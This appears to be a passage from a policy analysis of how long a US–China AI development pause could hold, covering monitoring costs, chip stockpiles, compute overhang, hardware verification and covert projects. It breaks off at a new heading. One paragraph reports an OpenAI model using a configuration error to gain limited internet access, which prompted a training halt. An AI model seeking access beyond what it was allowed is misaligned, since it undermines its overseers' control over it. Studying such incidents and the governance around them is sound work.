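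If Chinese research runs at about 45% of the American speed, as China's share of compute suggests, the closest match is the case in which diffusion supplies 41% of progress. Gan's agreement would then last about two months at the original price of monitoring and perhaps a year and a half at half that price. To last the intended five years, Plan A's complete halt would need much cheaper monitoring, a tight limit on new chips, or both.

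How long the agreement lasts also depends on how the countries expect a race to end. If the leader expects to win 55% of control instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, because the follower has less to gain from avoiding a race. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45% and the follower 55%, it lasts until month 25.7. So a leader that wants a long pause has a reason to offer its rival good terms.

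Gan's main example also keeps the follower's time to respond if the leader cheats fixed at 12 months, but new chips would help a leader's secret project too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond runs out before the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

### How far to trust the result

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the date the agreement ends is sensitive to them. Raising the value of control from 4 to 8 in the same formulas lengthens the necessary window to 8.9 months and ends the agreement at about month 11. If the value is below 2, cheating isn't worthwhile, so the countries would need no monitoring. Between 2 and about 2.7, cheating is worthwhile but restarting isn't, so monitoring can't deter anyone. Month 18.9 is therefore only an illustration.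 The finding that the window shrinks is better supported, since it holds in every case Gan tests where there is a window to begin with. It also barely depends on how fast AI develops at full speed, because doubling the length of the takeoff moves the end date only to month 19.1.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a false alarm ending the pause and starting a race, whether or not anyone is cheating. The advantage of cooperation over a race then falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the agreement ends at about month 16. This direct loss is modest. False alarms may do more harm by delaying responses, because a government that knows some alarms are false will spend longer checking a true one.

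Governments may also disagree about what the evidence means. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley recounts that the method was real but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side stressed the assumptions that suited it. Officials who wanted to resume AI development, or avoid resuming it, could argue the same way about an unexplained data centre. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. These measures would make a serious mistake less likely but take up some of the time available to respond.

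Another weakness is that Gan counts only the resources monitoring takes, although inspections can also expose secrets. Records of how a data centre uses its chips could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying, and the rival's politicians demand more access. If each additional inspection gives away more than the last, the full burden of monitoring grows as the window shrinks, and the agreement ends earlier than Gan calculates.

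Other omissions make restraint look harder to sustain. The governments in Gan's model make one set of decisions at each review date, while real governments would meet repeatedly, and the prospect of future cooperation can make cheating less attractive. Real governments could also renegotiate, buy better monitoring equipment or limit new chips when the window became too short.

### Would a temporary lead be decisive?

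In Gan's simulation, the leader still finishes first after a scheduled restart, so a breakout is worth 3.2 in the game only if being ahead is valuable in itself. But a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause takes the lead after 12 months and keeps it for at least two years. The follower's payoff from cheating depends on what it could do in that time.

People who expect an intelligence explosion think even a short lead could bring a large advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" because those months might separate human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. The survey also attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the view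 that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions this idea, but says it dominates Washington's AI policy circles and drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

A lead might also matter without an intelligence explosion if it crossed a particular military threshold. An OpenAI paper on international security considers a world in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. Such progress could threaten missile submarines, which survive a first strike because they are hard to find. But the example extends to 2040, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors. A follower that took the lead for two years might gain the designs without having time to do so.

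Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives broader reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, so better AI alone would not be enough. Overcoming nuclear deterrence would probably take a very large lead, and diminishing returns to compute and data could make one hard to build. A country that saw itself falling too far behind might also respond with sabotage or even missile strikes.

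*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States has gained little lasting advantage from its resources. The country had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet Chinese developers kept closing the gap. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also argues that the contest is too close for either country to gain a sustained, decisive lead. This is good evidence about open competition but weaker evidence about a breakout from a mutual pause. Chinese companies stayed close partly by learning from products and research they could see, whereas a secret project would publish nothing and its paused rival would not be trying to keep up.

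Other sceptics argue that the benefits come from using AI widely, which takes time. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the contest to a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, interviewed in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), likewise argues that adoption mattered more than breakthroughs in the rise of Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing a method, making products and changing how people work, which is slow, and sees a large gap between capable models and useful products.

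This argument is persuasive about economic power, because a state that gained a year's lead in secret could hardly rebuild its industries around the new models without anyone noticing. It is less reassuring about uses that need few people and little equipment. If an intelligence agency gained a lead in hacking like the one the best American models held over Kimi K3 in July, it could use that lead within weeks.

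The disagreement is partly about whether AI research will speed itself up, and evidence may not settle it in time. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds no consensus on whether automating AI research will lead to acceleration or a plateau. The two camps hold different assumptions about how the research works, so each can fit new data into its own view. For now, a lead of a few months looks sufficient for serious cyberattacks but not for disarming a nuclear power, unless an intelligence explosion happens in that time.

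When governments start level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead, so Gan asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If six months is enough, an agreement at the original price of monitoring can never begin. If it takes nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7; if it takes 12, until month 12.4; and if only completing an 18-month takeoff is decisive, until month 22.8. So the people most worried about losing a race have the most reason both to want a pause and to doubt that it would hold.

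### What near-real-time verification would change

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more optimistic because they expect much faster detection. They propose putting a security processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case, to prove to other countries what the chip has been doing. If such checks worked almost in real time, a country that cheated would have to complete a decisive move in perhaps hours. They do not think such a fast move is plausible at present.

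Their game is simpler than Gan's. A lasting agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth W, and losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Once a country finds that its rival is cheating, it races too. If the race carries a probability of catastrophe p, and the first to cheat wins with probability q, the agreement is stable when:

W · (1 − p) · q < 1

Suppose the value of winning, W, is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has a better than 74% chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance near 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater gains much of a lead. The margin is smaller if governments value winning more. At W = 2, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile, unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher.

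The two games differ on the effect of danger. For Aarne and Petrie, a more dangerous race makes an agreement more stable because cheating would start a race that neither side wants. In Gan's game, too much danger can make an agreement impossible because the honest state would not join the race. The difference comes from their assumptions about defeat. Aarne and Petrie assume defeat is no better than catastrophe, so a state has nothing to lose by racing. They concede that this is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Gan's treatment is more convincing on this point. Fast detection doesn't remove the problem, because a government that learns of cheating within hours still has to be willing to respond.

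Faster detection would still remove much of what makes Gan's agreement expire. Finding a secret project within a week, on average, requires an m of about 4.3, nearly 80 times the level that the governments in Gan's main example will pay for. But the cost need not rise in proportion if the monitoring is built into the chips, because most of the cost comes from designing and installing the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even duplicate security processors, one from each side, might add only about 10% to the cost of a chip.

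They also compare two ways of using the hardware. Chips could only report what they do, or they could block forbidden training. Blocking could lengthen restart time, because if one country found a way around the restriction, its rival might need a long time to unlock its own chips. Reporting leaves both sides free to respond at once, but an agreement based on it can collapse very suddenly, because both countries still have large amounts of compute that they could turn to forbidden work the same day.

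Nobody has yet shown that such hardware would withstand a determined government. Expert estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that might depend less on the chips. It would add narrow-purpose verification devices to data centres and use a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. IFP recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

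Devices like these can monitor only the chips that carry them. They might reveal forbidden training in a declared data centre within hours, yet miss a hidden site for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden facility, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one that large would be difficult to conceal. *Additional research for Plan A* also reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects. A government planning its response should therefore base its estimate of the detection delay on how long it would take to find a hidden site.

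## What chip stockpiles and idle data centres do to the recovery time

A government that has found a rival's secret advance still has to get its own laboratories back to full speed before the rival overtakes them. How long that takes depends partly on whether its chips stayed in use. Chips that were kept running for customers can return to research quickly, while chips left unpowered for a year may not. The total number of chips also matters, because it keeps growing unless governments stop it, and more chips speed up both the cheat and the state that has to respond.

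### Busy chips and idle ones

A laboratory can leave all its machines on during a training pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that normally gives half its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In one kind of pause, customers get all the compute. To restart training, engineers switch some of the machines from serving customers to training. These machines already have power, cooling and technicians.

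The switch would cut customers' share of the compute from 100% to 45%. Gan values their service by the square root of the compute behind it, so the service would lose about a third of its value. Companies with contracts to honour might well resist, and a government could lose time arguing if it had not decided in advance whose work would lose compute. A pause that moves the research chips to safety work avoids this problem, because customers keep their 45% throughout and the researchers can go back to capability work on the same machines.

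Some chips that serve customers can't help to train a frontier model, because training uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and so depends heavily on the connections between them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Nvidia wires 72 chips in a rack so tightly that they behave almost like one machine, and that Huawei plans groups of 8,192. Chips scattered over many small sites would be a poor substitute, so a state that wants a quick restart has to keep its large clusters whole. This matters less if AI agents do much of the research, because running agents is inference, which depends less on those connections. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

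In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI was tightening its security during that time, so restarting the chips presumably took less than 11 days. Like the pauses of that summer, this stop is weak evidence of how long recovery would take after years of restraint.

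Idle chips are expensive to keep. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. An idle reserve of that size would tie up about $50,000 per H100-equivalent and earn nothing. Its owner would still have to replace failed parts, test the network and hold on to power capacity that other customers want.

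There is little public evidence about how long such a site would take to restart after a year without power. New construction gives a rough upper limit. The fastest data centre in Finke's study took about four months to build, and a completed one with its chips installed should restart sooner. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, so a cluster built for one developer can later serve another. A government in a hurry could therefore use several companies' chips for one project.

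After a restart, a data centre must still finish a training run before it produces a better model. The largest run Epoch AI had recorded, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each H100-equivalent does about 10^15 useful operations a second, New Carlisle could repeat that run in just over eight days. But frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After 17 months at that rate, a run would be ten times larger, and the same site would need nearly three months. Laboratories save copies of a model during training, so a run that stopped halfway could continue from the last copy. A government planning its response should count training time separately from restart time, because its rival may keep the better model until the run ends.

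### Who has the chips

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, and the gap in new production is even wider. Somala and Bye compare the two leading chip designers.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | about 6 million |
| Power of the newest chip, in H100-equivalents | about 0.5 (Ascend 950) | about 3.5 (B300) |
| Output if every chip were the newest | about 750,000 H100-equivalents | about 21 million H100-equivalents |

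The ratio between these rounded figures is 28 to 1, and Somala and Bye put it at roughly 25 to 1. Neither column is a national total, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, other companies in both countries make AI chips, and Chinese developers also rent American chips abroad or smuggle them in.

Estimates of the existing stock are less lopsided. Dan Wang estimates in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at about nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research group Forethought. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate that China had about a fifth of America's compute now looks out of date. China's share of the stock is larger than its share of new production, probably because its companies bought many Nvidia chips before Washington tightened the export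 controls.

China's chips are also in smaller clusters. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that the Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Much of the American capacity belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% early in 2024. A national reserve would therefore, in practice, belong to these companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a count of chips inside a country's borders is only a rough guide to what the country can use, because customers elsewhere can rent many of the machines.

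A country with this much compute hardly needs to leave any idle. Parrack proposes capping what laboratories spend on research while they keep selling access to their models. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much left over as China would. The remaining American chips would earn money and could go back to research when needed. Parrack's case depends on the government being able to move them back, which is harder with five owners than with one.

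### Why a fixed reserve loses value

Suppose a government sets aside a tenth of its country's chips for an emergency. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows sixteenfold in two years, and the reserve falls to about 0.6% of the total. Measured growth has been slower than this.

| What grows | Growth per year | Relative size of a fixed reserve after two years |
|---|---|---|
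| Total compute, as Gan assumes | 4-fold | 1/16 |
| Total compute since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1/11 |
| Total compute in one recent year | 2.6-fold | 1/7 |
| Chips sold each quarter since 2024, by computing power | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Compute in the largest training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 1/25 |

The second row comes from Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the third from Li, and the fourth from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The three rows are consistent. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and have grown more slowly since. The total cannot outgrow sales for long, so its growth should settle near 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their present rate. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between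 two generations of Nvidia chips. A planner would do better to assume a sixth or a seventh than Gan's sixteenth.

Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips because developers have used a rising share of their chips for each run. If the trend continued, a reserve that could complete today's largest run in three months would need more than six years to complete the largest run of two years from now. A pause that both sides kept would stop training runs from growing, but the stock of chips might keep growing.

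A reserve should also stay large for longer relative to China's computing power than to America's. Somala and Bye expect that until 2030 Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia in the computing power it produces each year. If so, Huawei will not match Nvidia's 2026 output until about 2030. A reserve that was tiny compared with America's newer chips could still be large compared with the chips available to a Chinese project, provided that export controls held.

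Individual chips age more slowly than these ratios suggest. Nvidia's B300 does about three and a half times as much work as the H100, which first shipped in 2022, but the H100 is still about twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip of 2026. A frontier developer still uses Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, though not necessarily to train the largest models. Newer chips are also better at the less precise arithmetic that frontier systems increasingly use, so older ones may be further behind than a simple count shows. On this evidence, a stored chip remains useful for perhaps four years, and the reserve shrinks in relative terms mainly because everyone else keeps buying chips.

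A chip reserve can become more useful in absolute terms even as it shrinks relative to rivals' supplies. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a reserve that can train one model as good as today's best could train nine of them in two years. That would help a government that feared falling below a fixed military threshold, but not one whose rival had the same algorithms and more chips.

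### How growing compute shortens a recovery

Growth has the opposite effect on a laboratory that uses all its chips. Gan shows that if compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it puts the full half back into research, it moves faster than it would have without the pause and regains some of the lost time.

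Gan's other paper gives a formula for how much. Suppose that a laboratory at full speed would need 18 months to climb Gan's capability scale. If it pauses at the bottom for d months and then resumes, the climb takes:

T(d) = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1) · e^(−γd)]

γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which under Gan's square-root rule is half the growth rate of compute. The table compares Gan's assumed growth, the slower rate Li measured, and a freeze on new chips that ends when the pause does.

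| Length of pause | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | No new chips until the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 12.6 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 5.6 months | 18 months |

At Gan's growth rate, a laboratory that pauses for a year finishes only about five months late. A rival whose chip stock grows at the same rate gains just as much as the state trying to recover, so the response window shrinks during a pause.

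How a faster climb affects the danger depends on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, part of it comes from having a capable system in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model and is the same whether the step takes a week or a year. A faster climb therefore reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory would later spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the probability, because the laboratory would spend the pause holding a more dangerous model.

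Gan acknowledges that this result could reverse if the danger of each step rises more than in proportion to speed. That seems likely at the extremes. People with a month to test a new model can find faults they would miss in an afternoon, and a government can't respond to a warning about a system its developer has already replaced.

### The compute overhang

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues against letting compute build up. Plan A holds software back from about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, while the two countries keep building data centres. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

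Under the plan's projections, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that, so it is roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase would make it about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). Gan's square-root rule gives much smaller speedups.

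| Growth in compute | Speed-up at 5 times per tenfold | A one-year explosion then takes | Speed-up under the square-root rule | A one-year explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 | 10 weeks | 3.2 | 16 weeks |
| 100-fold | 25 | 2 weeks | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | about 600 | about 14 hours | 100 | under 4 days |

Neither rule is based on measurements over anything like this range. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research at today's laboratories about 1.9 times faster. Gan's square-root rule gives almost exactly that figure, while the steeper rule gives 2.4. This is some reason to prefer Gan's rule for small differences between existing laboratories, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which AI systems do all the research and extra chips mean extra researchers.

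The largest figures are hard to believe under either rule. For a year-long explosion to finish in 14 hours, it would have to run 600 times faster, and a training run of nearly three months would have to finish in a little over three hours. Extra chips can't shorten training without limit, because each adjustment to a model depends on the one before. But even the square-root rule shortens a year to five weeks by 2033, which is a problem because most governments take longer than that to agree on what a satellite photograph shows.

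Davidson also points out that as more countries and companies gathered enough compute, more projects would be able to start a fast explosion. Each could gain a decisive advantage within days by moving first, and would have to worry that another was about to do so. Under Plan A, the share of compute outside the United States and China grows from 12% to 45% by 2040, so even if those two governments trusted each other completely, they would still need to watch others.

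How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. For someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. Davidson is more worried about the case in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that case, a deal that piled up chips and then collapsed would cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

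Unused algorithms would build up alongside the chips. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms but makes them publish the results, and the body that runs the deal then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could start using every banned method at once. If research continued at its historical pace, three years of unused methods would be equivalent to having as much as 27 times as many chips. The plan's rules should slow that research considerably, and engineers would need time to make untested methods work in large systems. But published algorithms reach everyone, including states that never signed. A state that kept to the deal would have the same methods ready for its own restart, so they would speed up both sides without determining which one got ahead.

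### Three ways to manage compute during a slowdown

Plan A's supporters accept the overhang because they think compute is the safest source of progress. Chips are easier to count and guard than algorithms, which people can memorise and take elsewhere. Abundant compute also lets developers choose safer methods that use it less efficiently. For example, a large model that reasons in readable text is easier to check than a smaller one that reasons in strings of numbers, known as neuralese. Davidson agrees that this is a major advantage.

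The plan would greatly narrow America's lead over China. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from about 80% at the start to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. With the total 10,000 times larger, American compute would have grown about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. Under the square-root rule, American research could then restart about 66 times faster than before the deal and Chinese research about 160 times faster. America's advantage in research speed would fall from a factor of about 3.2 to 1.3. Both countries would recover almost at once, but China would now be nearly as fast as the United States. To address this, the plan would have each country able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails, which works only if each would really do so.

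Davidson leans towards the reverse policy, which bans new AI chips and chip factories and lets capability rise slowly through better software. New chips would no longer shorten the time available to catch a cheat, and research would restart at about today's speed. The United States would keep most of its advantage in compute, which would please Washington but might stop China from signing.

The main drawback is that software leaks, so a hidden project that could never acquire a hundred times more chips might acquire a better algorithm overnight. Davidson suggests tighter security, a preference for algorithms that work only on very large systems, and frontier software designed to run badly on any chips except those of the legal projects. These measures would help against a small group, but less against a government with many chips of its own. Developers would also have to learn earlier how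 to control systems that reason in neuralese, and the AI helping them would be less capable.

Davidson is unsure which policy is safer, but prefers freezing hardware because a freeze is easier to reverse. Governments that start with a freeze can add chips later, although they would have to wait for them. If they build first and then change their minds, they would have to persuade owners to destroy data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars. This is a strong argument for a freeze if a government doubts it can detect cheating, because it is choosing a policy before it knows how good the inspectors will be.

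In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a draft agreement to stop both routes. Besides the limits on training and research described earlier, it would move all large groups of chips to monitored sites. A US–China council would run the agreement. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the machines. The limit outside these sites, 16 H100-equivalents, is about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices.

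This draft is strict, but it would slow a restart less than a reader might expect, because the chips would stay powered and connected to serve customers. A site the size of New Carlisle could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 24 minutes and repeat the Grok 4 run in just over a week. Inspectors would therefore have to notice within minutes that a site had switched from inference to training, or be able to stop it. New chips would also keep arriving at the monitored sites unless governments limited production, so an overhang could build up under this draft too. The restrictions on research would at least prevent a large stock of unused algorithms from building up as well.

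| Policy | Chips during the slowdown | Software during the slowdown | Effect of a sudden end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grow about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Companies publish new methods, but may not use dangerous ones | Both countries move very fast, and China is much closer to the United States |
| Davidson's alternative | No new chips | Improves slowly | Both countries start at about today's research speed, with better models |
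| The MIRI draft | Move to monitored sites, where new ones join them | Research restrictions hold it back | Both countries can train within days, from older models and methods |

Scher and colleagues would accept the loss of America's technological lead because they think a race to superintelligence is far more dangerous. They expect that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The halt they propose could last decades. By then every chip now in use would have worn out, and the speed of a restart would depend on whether ordinary customers had kept the chip factories in business.

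Governments could also let the chip supply grow slowly instead of freezing it or leaving it unlimited. If the number of chips doubled every two years instead of every six months, a laboratory returning from a three-year pause would need roughly a year to climb Gan's capability scale, instead of under four months. Customers would still get more compute each year, and the factories would stay open. Both governments would also keep most of the time they had to notice cheating and respond, which they would not under Plan A's building programme or with an unlimited supply to monitored sites.

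## How much a hidden computing project could achieve

Plan A, Davidson's freeze and the MIRI draft all rely on inspectors finding nearly every large group of chips. A state that wanted to cheat would hold some chips back for a covert AI project while claiming to comply. With few chips and little chance of getting more, the project would probably need around a decade or longer to overtake the most advanced legal AI. That estimate depends on how much outside research reaches the project, and it no longer holds if someone finds a far more efficient way to train AI.

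### How many chips could stay hidden

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A projects that the two governments would trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the others. Plan A estimates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and trained military AI on them, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

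The group's other figures are lower. A comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, quotes the group's detailed study of covert projects. The study estimates that a skilled Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. The table compares the estimates with the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario projects for the start of 2029.

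| Estimate | Share of the world's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors fail to trace | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Likely range for a skilled effort (80% confidence) | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Median, given as a number of chips | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Median, given as a share | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

The 1.5% is close to the top of the range, so a country would have to cheat very successfully to reach it. The two medians match if the world's stock of chips has grown to 300 million by the time the deal begins, which is plausible because the controls take full effect only in early 2030. Both medians leave out the chance that inspectors later find the chips. The project in the scenario is a third to a half of the median size, so a hidden project could progress faster than this one does.

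Smuggling shows that diversion on this scale is possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the median. But the smugglers were evading American export controls, and China had not agreed to open its data centres to inspectors. The median is also only 0.33% of the 2029 stock, so the 98.5% figure could still be right even if inspectors found none of these chips.

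### What a small share of compute can do

If half of the 200 million chips do AI research, a covert project with 500,000 chips has 0.5% as much research compute as the legal world. Under Gan's square-root rule, the project's research runs at √0.005, or about 7% of full speed. If ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, the project runs at about 2.5% of full speed. The AI Futures Project now guesses that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to eight. At six times slower, the project would run at 1.6% of full speed.

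A reader of Plan A asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. In the racing version of the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the date the deal takes full effect. In the cheating version, the covert project reaches it in about 2044. One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

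The size of the handicap depends on what the project is compared with. In a race, each laboratory works mostly alone and repeats much of what its rivals do, so a year of progress takes one leading laboratory's compute, not the whole world's. According to another reply from the team behind the plan, a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that means a thirtieth of one laboratory's compute, the project would be considerably faster.

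| Effect of a tenfold cut in compute | Time to do one year's work with 1/200 of the compute | With 1/30 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times slower (square-root rule) | 14 years | 5½ years |
| 5 times slower | 41 years | 11 years |
| 6 times slower | 62 years | 14 years |

The last column seems the better guide to how soon a covert project could become dangerous. Even there, the AI Futures Project's best guess gives 14 years, in line with the scenario's date. The square-root rule gives a much more worrying figure, and Parrack's estimate for today's laboratories fits that rule.

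These times assume that the project gets no more chips. In Gan's model, a project working at 7% of the leader's initial speed would need about 37 years to climb the whole capability scale with a fixed stock of chips. Starting with twice as many chips would cut this to 26 years, but doubling the stock every six months, as Gan assumes open programmes do, would cut it to under five. Inspectors would therefore gain more from stopping the flow of new chips than from finding the last few old ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly finds, in its model, that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

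A secret advance takes 12 months in Gan's game, rather than a decade, because Gan's follower is mostly copying a frontier that already exists. By the simple catch-up formula, a project working at 7% would close a six-month gap in about 16 months, and one at 2.5% in about 23. Either project would then have nobody to copy. A covert project could therefore catch up with a frozen leader within two years and still take a decade or more to get far beyond it.

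### What leaks from the legal world

Under Plan A, legal AI development keeps advancing the frontier until the mid-2030s, and some of its progress reaches the covert project. One of the plan's authors estimates how much would reach it under three sets of rules. Total research transparency makes training code and algorithms public but keeps weights secret. Filtered transparency shows the code only to selected auditors and researchers, who live in long-term isolation and send out agreed safety information. Algorithmic security also isolates them, but lets almost no information out.

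The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute, whose results are stored in the weights. Under total research transparency, 67% of the algorithms and data and 10% of the weights leak in usable form, so the project gets 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38% of legal progress. (The author labels the 67% as progress defended, but the total comes out only if it is the part that leaks.)

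To see what this does to the timetable, suppose the legal world makes one full-speed year's worth of progress over several years and then stops. If the covert project starts level and the leaks simply add to its own work, it draws level again after:

(1 − share leaked) / own research speed

| Rules on openness | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked | Years to draw level at 7% of full speed | At 2.5% |
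|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 | 41 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 13 | 38 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 11 | 31 |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 9 | 25 |

Choosing total research transparency over algorithmic security shortens the breakout time by about four years, to nine, if the hidden project works at 7% of full speed. That is less than the decade the plan is meant to last. The plan still favours openness so that outsiders can check the companies' safety decisions. The same author estimates that regulators and the public would see 90% of the information that matters for those decisions, compared with 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security.

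The comparison with a single laboratory makes openness look riskier. Under the square-root rule, a project with a thirtieth of a laboratory's compute would work at 18% of the laboratory's full speed. If the legal world spread a year of progress over five years, it would move at 20%. Leaks would give the project 38% of that progress, raising its speed to about 26%, so it would pull ahead of the legal world from the start and the slowdown would not be safe.

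Theft of the weights could also overturn these estimates. The AI Futures Project assumes that the governments soon become confident they can prevent theft, and that they resume scaling in January 2030. Without that confidence, it thinks they should stay paused. It also wants better ways to limit what a cheat could gain by distilling legal models. A cheat would find it difficult to use those models directly as researchers, because the data centres running them would monitor customers' requests.

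### A much more efficient method

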